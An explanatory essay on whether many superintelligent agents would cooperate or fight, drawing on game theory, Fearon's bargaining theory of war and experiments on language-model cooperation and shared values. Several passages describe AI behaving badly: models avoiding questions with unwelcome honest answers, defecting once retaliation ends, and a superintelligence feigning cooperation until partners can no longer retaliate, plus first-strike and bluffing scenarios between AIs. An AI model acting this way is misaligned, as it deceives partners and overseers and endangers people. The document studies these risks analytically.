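# How cohesive a population of superintelligent agents could become, from rivalry to coordination

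## What would it mean for a population of superintelligences to be cohesive?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. There could be many superintelligences, because software is easy to copy and many groups are building advanced AI, though early discussions often pictured a single one in control of everything. The members of such a population might fight, ignore one another, trade, keep common rules or merge. Cohesion is the degree to which the population acts without wasteful conflict, whatever the reason. Most of the tools for studying it come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and many of the questions come from philosophy. Researchers have recently added experiments on groups of AI agents, though these agents are much weaker than superintelligences.

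Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The social skills matter for cohesion because such a system would negotiate better than any diplomat. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no single person can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. But an ensemble of networked computers can qualify. If a thousand copies of one model run on a thousand machines, it may be unclear whether to count one superintelligence or a thousand.

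"Agent" is a looser term. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve it for AI systems that are more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed, but they acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. They also point out that developers can spread the vast cost of training one model over millions of running instances, which is perhaps the clearest reason to expect a population of agents.

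Game theorists write an agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) explains that two utility functions express the same preferences if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. An agent that assigns three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 3 therefore has the same preferences as one that assigns them 10, 12 and 16. Utility functions are an idealisation, since real systems may have goals too changeable or inconsistent to fit one.

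A multipolar world has several agents with comparable power and none in control of the rest. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the contrasting case, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine, so it need not be a single mind.

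### From cross-purposes to unity

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft paper, describes a range of cohesion for the "cosmic host", the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of existence. At one end, the host's members act at cross-purposes, either in open conflict or without coordination. Next, the members are independent, and their aims have no bearing on one another. Further along, they are cohesive and cooperative, and at the far end the host is fully unified.

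Bostrom's host includes galactic civilisations, the operators of simulated worlds and divine beings, as well as superintelligences. Some of these are unified by definition, such as the greatest conceivable being of certain theologies. This section leaves simulators and deities aside. Superintelligent agents are not unified by definition, so any cohesion among them needs a cause. Bostrom suggests a few possible causes, including a common course of development that gives the members similar goals, and a strong arbitrator that even warring members would welcome. The draft lists these possibilities without assigning a probability to any point on the range from rivalry to coordination.

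The order of the points can also mislead. Two superintelligences, one devoted to proving theorems and the other to breeding orchids, might each have more energy and room than they can use. They would never cooperate, but they would waste nothing on conflict. If cohesion means the absence of wasteful conflict, this pair is more cohesive than two trading partners who periodically sabotage each other, even though "independent" is below "cooperative" on the range. If energy became scarce, the pair would become rivals without any change in what they want. The order can mislead partly because the labels describe different things. "Independent" describes what the members want, "cooperative" describes how they behave, and "unified" describes how many agents there are.

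### Same goals, joint action, single agency

Wanting the same things, acting together and being one agent often coincide, and writers on the subject often confuse them, but each can occur without the others.

Agents with a common aim can still get in one another's way. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to make driving decisions. One copy learned an American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to both. The two drivers were supposed to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for base models without this training. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the drivers conflicting conventions, the result shows only that a common aim does not guarantee joint action, not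 how often such failures would happen in practice. Hammond and colleagues expect these failures to fade as AI systems improve. If agents have the same preferences, one can announce its move and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. This doesn't work when a decision must be made in a split second or communicating takes too many resources.

Agents have the same goal, in the sense that matters here, only if they rank outcomes identically. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have goals that match word for word, but any outcome that pleases one disappoints the other. Hammond and colleagues call such goals symmetric, and contrast them with the goals of teammates, who win or lose together. A thousand copies of a single AI would therefore be rivals if each tried to maximise its own holdings, even if their code were identical.

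Agents can act together without a common goal, as buyers and sellers do in any market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simple example. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. If they swap, they act together and both benefit, but they remain separate agents with conflicting goals.

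Sourbut and colleagues formalise this separation by requiring that measures of how similar agents' preferences are and how well the agents work together can vary independently. In their example, two self-driving cars each get a payoff of 6 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road, less a penalty for congestion if both choose the same route. If each car could have the motorway to itself, the average payoff would be 6. The best achievable average is 4, with one car on each road. The other two points are lost because the cars' preferences are incompatible, and no amount of skill or good faith can recover them. Any further loss, below an average of 4, is due to how the cars acted.

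Finally, a single agent can fail on both counts. In a 1991 example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, the philosopher Gregory Kavka divided one hungry person into two "subagents": Arnold, who cares about health, and Eppie, who cares about taste. Arnold's favourite snack is a granola bar and Eppie's is chocolate gelato, but both rank orange sherbet second and no snack last. If each insists on the favourite, the person buys nothing, and both subagents do worse than they would have with sherbet. A person divided this way may not really be one agent, but then whether something counts as one agent depends on how closely one looks. A superintelligence built from many parts could deal with its neighbours as a single party even while its parts are deadlocked.

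The concept of a singleton spans all three ideas. Bostrom uses the term for a world state, a lone dominant AI, a population that lives by one self-enforcing moral code, and a population whose members have all come to hold fundamentally the same values. Their common feature, according to Bostrom, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. He adds that the moral code must be prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated behaviour. He sets no matching condition for shared values, but the driving experiment suggests that one is needed, because agents with the same values may still need some way to settle who pulls over to which side.

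### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

In the swap of caps, Bill is better off keeping his own cap whatever Rose does, and the same holds for Rose. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that writers on cooperation use most. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it, around 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint silence to joint confession. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". For two superintelligences, cooperating might mean disarming, and defecting might mean keeping their weapons.

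With a standard set of payoffs, the game looks like this. In each cell, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. The reasoning contains no mistake, so greater intelligence does not obviously solve the problem.

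A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, such as the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. It includes every cell in the table except mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium.

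Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a situation where the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. This includes wars and lawsuits, and also the slow ruin of a fishery that everyone overuses. "Costly conflict", a slightly narrower term, is an outcome worse for every party than some other outcome open to them. Both terms are broader than the everyday word because they don't require anyone to intend harm. They are also narrower in one respect, because they exclude outcomes on the frontier, even those that are dreadful for somebody. If one superintelligence surrendered everything to another without a struggle, and no alternative would have helped one of them without hurting the other, there would be no conflict in this sense.

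Some strategic problems differ from the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each prefers to go straight if the other swerves, but to swerve if the other goes straight, because a crash is the worst result for both. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt whatever the other hunts, and both prefer the stag.

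Present-day AI agents do fall into this trap. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The models defected throughout, whether large or small, and whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. They were playing only for points in a described game, and they were far from superintelligent. Still, the finding fits the theory, in which defection is the rational choice for any agent that cares only about its own score and has no other way to influence its opponent.

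### A rough measure of cohesion

One possible measure of cohesion, if only an illustrative one, is the share of possible joint gains that the agents achieve. This is their total payoff minus what they would get without cooperating, divided by the most that cooperation could add. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests the social behaviour of language-model agents, includes the same quantity in reverse, as the gap between the agents' total payoff and the highest attainable total.

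In the prisoner's dilemma above, the joint payoff is 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation. If W is the total that a pair of agents actually achieves, then

share of joint gains = (W − 2) / (6 − 2).

A pair that defects in every round scores 0%, and a pair that cooperates in every round scores 100%. A pair that cooperates in half its rounds and defects together in the other half averages a combined payoff of 4 per round, which scores 50%.

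The measure can mislead in the other two cells, where one agent defects and the other cooperates. The total is 5 and the score is 75%, well above that of the pair that cooperates half the time, yet the cooperator gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had if both had defected. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes dilemmas with a "foul-dealer", a defector who leaves the cooperators worse off than universal defection would. His main example is disarmament, where everyone gains if all disarm, but a lone holdout can subjugate the rest. A population in which one superintelligence held the others down could therefore score as more cohesive than a population of wary equals.

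The score also doesn't distinguish this from a much milder arrangement in which two agents take turns exploiting each other. They too total 5 per round and score 75%, but each averages 2.5, well above what mutual defection would give. (Steady cooperation still beats taking turns, at 3 each, though that isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma.) A partial fix is to also check whether any agent gets less over time than it would from mutual defection, as the foul-dealer's victim does and the agents taking turns do not.

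Adding up payoffs raises a deeper problem, because each agent's utility scale is arbitrary. If all of A's payoffs are multiplied by ten, A's preferences don't change, and neither does any strategic argument about the game. But mutual defection now totals 11, mutual cooperation 33, and A exploiting B 50. A exploiting B becomes the joint optimum, with a score of 100%, and mutual cooperation drops to 56%. The measure makes sense only when there is an independent reason to put the agents on one scale, such as payoffs in energy or money that they value equally.

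Economists and computer scientists have an older measure, the price of anarchy. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on how well such models coordinate without communicating, defines it as the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the total in the worst equilibrium. For the payoffs above, it is 6 divided by 2, or 3. The ratio measures how much uncoordinated self-interest can reduce the total in a given situation, so it is the same whether or not the agents in that situation cooperate. Comparing populations requires a measure closer to the share of joint gains, despite its flaws.

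A high share can have very different causes. For example, suppose both agents in the table cared only about the joint total. Each would then value mutual cooperation at 6, either mixed outcome at 5, and mutual defection at 2. Cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other agent did, so the dilemma would disappear without any promise, threat or enforcer.

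## Would they come to want the same things?

Agents that cared only about the joint total, as in the last example, would have no reason to deceive, threaten or disarm one another. So the simplest way for a population of superintelligences to become cohesive would be to end up with the same goals. Bostrom's draft on the cosmic host suggests several ways this could happen without anyone arranging it.

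### Why goals might converge

Some thinkers hold that all sufficiently enlightened minds come to share the same preferences, either necessarily or as a strong tendency. On the stronger view, there is a truth about what is worth wanting, and any mind clever enough will find it, much as competent mathematicians accept the same theorems. But the mind would also have to be motivated by that truth, and smokers can know that cigarettes are bad for them and still want the next one.

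Convergence could also come from the way societies develop. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies with AI advisers and reliable means of redesigning themselves might be drawn towards the same values or norms, wherever they started. For example, if only a few ways of running such a society are stable, a rigid hierarchy and a loose federation might both end up with one of them. Human societies have not converged much so far, but Bostrom doesn't consider this strong evidence about the future, because the technological background will change so much. That is reasonable, but it also means that history offers little support for convergence. The power to redesign oneself could also work against convergence. An agent that wants orchids might use it to fix its goals in place, because a future self with other interests would grow fewer orchids.

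AIs might also come to want similar things because of failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. There is no limit to the number of goals an unaligned AI could have, but Bostrom points out that nearly all the failures that actually happen might err in the same direction. For example, if every developer rewards whatever looks good to an evaluator, they might all unintentionally produce AIs that care about looking good. Bostrom claims only that current knowledge can't rule this out.

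The standard reason to doubt convergence is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent. If the thesis is right, the theorem-prover and the orchid-grower of the previous section could be equally intelligent, and neither would be making a mistake.

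The thesis is about what is possible, so it contradicts only the view that enlightened minds must converge on the same goals. Cars can be any colour, yet most are white, black or grey. Superintelligences could likewise have almost any goal and still mostly have similar ones, because of how people built them or what they went through afterwards. Whether they converge would then depend on their history, not on intelligence alone.

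### When the same goal makes rivals

Even if all the agents came to want the same kind of thing, they might not be united, because copies of one AI would be rivals if each wanted the most for itself. Philosophers call a goal such as "high reward for me" agent-relative, because "me" means a different agent for each copy. An agent-neutral goal, such as "malaria should disappear", describes the same state of the world whoever holds it.

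One way to tell whether agents share a goal or each want something for themselves is to swap their positions. Suppose two copies of one model, A and B, share 100 processors. A has 80 and B has 20, and then they swap. If both copies want the processors to work on a malaria vaccine, and it makes no difference which copy runs them, neither copy minds the swap. If each copy wants processors for itself, A prefers the first arrangement and B prefers the second. Each copy's utility is then the number of processors it has. The two utilities always add up to 100, so any gain for one copy is an equal loss for the other.

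Now suppose that A could get 20% more work out of the processors by running all of them together. If B wants the vaccine, it will hand over its share, and it will even agree to A switching it off. If B wants processors for itself, it will refuse unless A offers something in return. The copies may have identical code in both cases, and may predict each other equally well. (Whether similar agents can use such predictions to cooperate is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

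Cohesion also depends on what each agent counts as itself. Copies that count every copy of their model as themselves will act as teammates, though they may still be rivals of another developer's model. A copy that counts only the process now running as itself will have a competitor even in its own successor tomorrow. Training might produce either of these views, or something less clear-cut. So even if all alignment failures led to the same kind of goal, cohesion would depend on which kind. If every agent wanted reward for itself, for example, their goals would have converged completely, but they would still have strong reasons to fight each other.

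### Do separately built models grow alike?

Language models offer a first test of convergence, since many companies build them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They compared the functions using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of values are proportional. Larger models had more similar utilities, and the trend held across different classes of model. The suspected cause is that developers use much of the same text for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

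Models have also become more similar in a task with no correct answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picks 14. Two readers share about 4 of them, and two leading models from rival companies share almost 9. Some of this overlap comes from the position and length of the sentences. Corrected for that, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, compared with 0.040 between two readers. Agreement also rose with model size, but in this sample the effect of size could not be separated from that of release date.

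In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas adapted from Reddit, where each possible action expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. They profiled each model by counting how often it favoured each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each person answered only about a hundred questions and most models answered 15,000, so chance affected the human profiles far more. Two models can also favour a value equally often while choosing differently in many individual dilemmas. Still, a model's country of origin made almost no difference to its profile. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten models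 from nine providers. All ten gave the least weight to sanctity, and eight gave the most to authority.

Models agree less when they have to do something. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, which chose between tasks and then had to start on the one they had chosen. Their rankings of question types typically correlated at 0.79, but their rankings of professional tasks correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement at all. Models tended to resemble others of similar strength. When the experimenters invited the models to write about anything they liked, 84% of the essays were contemplative in tone. But when the models had internet access and a computer to run commands on, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

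Other researchers doubt that models are so alike, or that they have settled values to compare. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models' open-ended answers are nearly uniform. They found that much of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt, though some remains unexplained. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test of whether models' preferences stay consistent as the wording of the options changes by degrees. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. Wang and colleagues did find that more capable models are less likely to prefer one question to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But avoiding such cycles is a weaker requirement, since an agent can do so and still fail to extend its preferences sensibly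 to new cases.

On balance, the evidence favours some convergence in what models judge and say. It fits Bostrom's idea of a shared developmental history better than his idea of enlightenment, since models that learn from the same text and similar human feedback would probably become alike whether or not they were discovering any truth. They may also fail in similar ways. All 20 models in the study by Wang and colleagues avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which their developers presumably didn't intend. A superintelligence that learned mainly from its own experiments might have much less in common with its peers.

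### The same skill, different cooperation

Game experiments produced different results. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, coordination problems and several prisoner's dilemmas, one of which had the same payoffs as the table in the previous section. The models made about 827,000 decisions over 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told the number in advance. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect".

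The models were similarly competent. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, they bid close to what the prize was worth, which is the theoretical optimum. Affonso found that the coefficient of variation between models (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 0.06 for success at coordination and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. But in the ten games that tested cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

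These two models did not face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones such as GPT-5 Nano, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies. The other nine, which were more advanced and included Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies. Some of the gap could therefore come from the company each model kept. A fairer comparison is how each model responded to its partner's last move:

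| Cooperation rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 71.5 | 56.2 | 1.5 |
| After partner cooperated | 92.8 | 77.5 | 2.1 |
| After partner defected | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Round 9 | 55.6 | 54.1 | 1.3 |
| Round 10 (last) | 56.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation and GPT-5 Nano almost never did, so the difference between them is not just a matter of opponents.

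Affonso concludes that a model's provider explains more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. This conclusion rests on averages and ranges, because there were too few models per provider for a formal test. The ranges overlap heavily, with rates of 39% to 72% for Anthropic's models, 2% to 54% for OpenAI's and 8% to 57% for Google's. The four advanced Anthropic models were within three percentage points of one another, but OpenAI's models varied almost as much as the whole sample, so knowing the provider helps predict a new model's rate much less for some providers than for others.

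When a model plays with its own copy, the copy's points still go to the copy, so these matches are relevant to goals that refer to the agent itself. Most of the sixteen models cooperated with their own copies about as often as with other models, or somewhat more.

### Steering models towards one outlook

A common set of written principles might bring differing models together. A 2026 forum post, *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, describes an attempt to do this with the idea of the cosmic host. First, six simulated delegates amended a list of basic principles. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the delegates included a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the cosmic host. The resulting constitutions expressed either 10% or 90% confidence that such a host exists. Models then read a constitution and faced 30 dilemmas drawn from science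 fiction, fantasy and myth. In each, they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or follow whatever norms the host might have.

Without a constitution, the Claude models leaned towards human welfare and the GPT models towards reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18% of the time, more often than either group. That rate rose to 35% after it read the 90% constitution, while the 10% version lowered it by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by only 3 points, and GPT-5.4 shifted about as little. The sample was small, with 30 dilemmas and usually three runs, so a 17-point change amounts to about five dilemmas and a 3-point change to about one.

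The instructions changed the differences between families less than new releases did. Gemini 3.1 Pro began closer to the Claude and GPT models than its predecessor had, and the same constitution moved it by 12 points, compared with 17 for the predecessor. Before reading anything, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured human welfare about 20 points less often than Opus 4.5 did. Models from the same company also reacted differently to the same text. Opus 4.5 mostly moved from human welfare to reducing suffering, while Sonnet 4.5 moved more towards the host.

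Other tests have also found differences under pressure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports results for one leading model from each of six developers, all given identical prompts that pushed them to act against their training. The models differed in how far they complied and in what they did instead, such as refusing outright or offering an alternative. But prompting is a weak intervention compared with training, so none of these results shows that the differences would survive a serious effort to remove them.

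### What a game can reveal about goals

The same behaviour can come from different goals, so cooperation rates alone don't show that Opus 4.6 cares about its partners or that GPT-5 Nano cares only about itself. In round 9, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate. In round 10, when defection could no longer bring retaliation, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether and Opus 4.6 continued. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have been inclined to reason about the final round.

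Defection is ambiguous as well, because an agent that isn't selfish may still defect. Suppose an agent counts each of its own points as 1 and each of its partner's points as w. If its partner cooperates in the standard game, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent should cooperate if w is more than two thirds, even in a single round. But in a harsher version that Affonso also used, a lone defector gets 7, so w would have to exceed four thirds. An agent that valued both players' points equally would therefore defect against a cooperating partner, because the total would be 7 instead of 6. Two such agents would want exactly one of them to defect, and they would need some way to decide which.

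It is also unclear whether points in a described game matter to a model at all. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference rankings to seven models that predicted about 94% of their further choices. Yet offering the models outcomes they ranked highly had no reliable effect on how well they worked. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values models professed in a questionnaire and those they acted on in dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models' moral judgements closely tracked those of the human majority, but that the models and the people relied on different mixes of moral grounds.

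Game results are better evidence of how an agent will behave in similar circumstances than of what it wants. That behaviour matters for cohesion whatever the agent's goals are, because others can benefit from a reliable cooperator without knowing why it cooperates. But an agent may stop cooperating when circumstances change. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less than Opus 4.6 from the start, but it cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, which gave little warning that it would stop altogether in the tenth. A superintelligence that wanted only its own points could cooperate for far longer, and its partners might not discover this until they had lost the power to retaliate.

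## Why would superintelligences ever fight, if fighting is wasteful?

Agents with different goals have reason to compete, but it is less clear why they would fight. A war between superintelligences could destroy power stations and data centres that either side would have liked to keep, and both would know this beforehand. Whatever the war settled, they could have agreed to the same result without the destruction. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) poses this puzzle about states. Fearon argues that a good explanation must show what keeps the two sides from a settlement that both would prefer. It isn't enough to point out that war can be profitable or that no world government forbids it.

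Superintelligences might always find a settlement instead of fighting, an idea Allan Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human abilities or better. Dafoe's term appears in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces a series of posts by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The main analysis in the series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), is less optimistic. It builds on Fearon's work and traces wasteful conflict between rational agents to private information, an inability to commit, miscoordination, or preferences under which agents lose little by fighting. Clifton believes this list is complete, apart from a few implausible exceptions. A rational agent here is one that maximises its expected utility, the average of its possible payoffs weighted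 by their probabilities.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that superintelligences A and B both claim a solar array worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins the whole array with probability 0.6, and the fighting uses up 10 worth of each side's resources. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. The total is only 80 because the war wastes 20. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, to fighting. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range, and in this simple case its width equals the total amount the war would waste.

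Fearon proves that whenever fighting is wasteful, there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, given three assumptions. The first is that each side has some true probability of winning, even if neither knows it. The second is that neither side prefers an even chance of the whole prize to a certain half. The third is that the prize can be divided.

The last assumption is weaker than it looks. When two agents want the same indivisible object, they can take turns with it, draw lots, or let one take it and compensate the other. According to Fearon, Mafia families have used lotteries to divide up construction contracts without a war. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so a dispute over an indivisible object can become a commitment problem.

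The range doesn't determine which split the two sides will choose. A would like 69, and B would like A to have 51. Both want to avoid a war, but each also wants a larger share, and that desire for more causes most of the trouble.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose B believes A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B then expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will accept nothing less. A, which still puts its own chance at 0.6, insists on at least 50. The two demands total 110, more than the 100 at stake, so no deal is possible, although the true bargaining range is as wide as before.

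Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances of winning. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. For example, B may have found a flaw in A's security. Generals may also disagree because of pride or muddled thinking. Superintelligences would probably be less prone to wishful thinking, but they could still have secrets.

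They might also have little other evidence to rely on. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that it is unclear how AI systems work, and that a new kind of war has no track record from which to estimate the odds. Goldstein is writing about wars between people and AIs of roughly human ability. Two superintelligences might understand each other far better, but their first war would also have no precedent.

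Two superintelligences, A and B, can end up at war even if they agree about the odds. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know what the war would cost B. There is a 60% chance that it would cost B 30, in which case B would settle for 10, and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 10, in which case B would insist on 30. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts only if war would cost it 30. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 50 to A (an expected 60 minus its own cost of 10). Demanding 90 therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, so A does better on average by demanding 90 than by demanding 70, despite the 40% risk of war.

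A could ask B what a war would cost, but B would say 10 in both cases because that answer would win it a better offer, so A would learn nothing. B could try to prove its resolve by doing something a less determined agent wouldn't dare to do, such as arming its weapons. But such signals are convincing because they are dangerous, and Fearon notes that they can make war more likely.

An agent with nothing to gain from bluffing may still need to keep secrets. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies. Russia might have compromised if it had known what Japan knew, but Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

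AIs may be able to avoid this problem because they are software. Clifton suggests that two AIs could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information needed for a bargain. In the Japanese case, copies of each side could have studied both sets of war plans and reported only each side's odds of winning.

More generally, an agent could disclose information conditionally. Suppose that A's strength depends partly on a secret weapon, and that A can't prove its strength without revealing the design. A agrees to reveal everything if B first commits not to use the design against A. They then settle the dispute with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the prize as a war would, without the losses from fighting. Clifton cites a 2022 result, from joint work with Anthony DiGiovanni, that agents who can both disclose conditionally and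 make commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning one without waste.

Sometimes agents will disclose their strength unconditionally. The strongest have an incentive to prove how strong they are, because weaker rivals will then give way. Once they have done so, rivals can infer that a silent agent isn't among the strongest, so the next strongest gain by offering proof too, and so on down the line. Economists call this process unravelling. It can stall if the proof would also expose a weakness. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), an economic model that isn't about AI, identifies a further risk. In some of its equilibria, an agent that can show evidence does worse than it would if it couldn't.

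Conditional disclosure also requires technology that early systems may lack. An AI might be able to start a destructive war before it could design a successor that others can inspect. Even if it knew how, the work might take so long that a rival would gain a decisive lead. These obstacles should matter less as AIs become more capable, but Clifton raises another that might persist. The willingness of a vast and complex AI civilisation to fight may depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. They would also need to check that they were simulating the real civilisation and not a decoy.

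Private information makes war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In a large population, war could be likely even if it were rare between any given pair. Twenty superintelligences form 190 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of going to war, the chance of at least one war would be about 85%.

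### Bargains that will not last

Now suppose that A and B have no secrets, and both know that A's chance of winning will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.2 because B is building better weapons. After the change, B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would concede at most 30. A can expect 50 by fighting today, so it fights. B would promise A a permanent share of 55 to prevent the war, but both know that B would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon explains that a declining power attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a later attack.

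B could try to compensate A in advance. Suppose the array produces a quarter of its total value before the balance of power changes, and A receives and uses all of it, which gives A 25. B could then expect 0.8 × 75 − 10 = 50 from a war over the remaining 75, so it would concede up to 25 more to avoid one. A's total would be 50, just enough to match what it could get by fighting now. If B bargained as hard as possible later, A would need half the total value in advance. Advance compensation is therefore more useful when power changes slowly, because the array produces more before the change.

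Goldstein worries about sudden changes because AI systems can gain abilities abruptly with more data and computing power, and may be able to improve themselves. But these gains matter here only if they change the systems' relative strength. If two superintelligences improved at the same pace, their odds against each other could stay the same while both became much more powerful.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem, even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 55 − 10 = 45. They would need a total of 110 to both prefer peace, but there is only 100 to share. Both would still prefer a fair split to a war entered on equal terms, but neither could trust the other not to strike. The prospect of future dealings may not prevent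 an attack, because a destroyed victim can't retaliate.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks these advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. If one superintelligence could disable another with a single cyberattack, it might be more tempted to strike first than any power was in 1914. It would be less tempted if its rival had working copies in many places.

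Some prizes are sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use the new position to demand more. Superintelligences might have the same difficulty bargaining over processors, which would make whoever gained them stronger. However, Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. Agents can exchange computing power a little at a time, so disputes over it may be less likely to lead to war than disputes over a strategic island.

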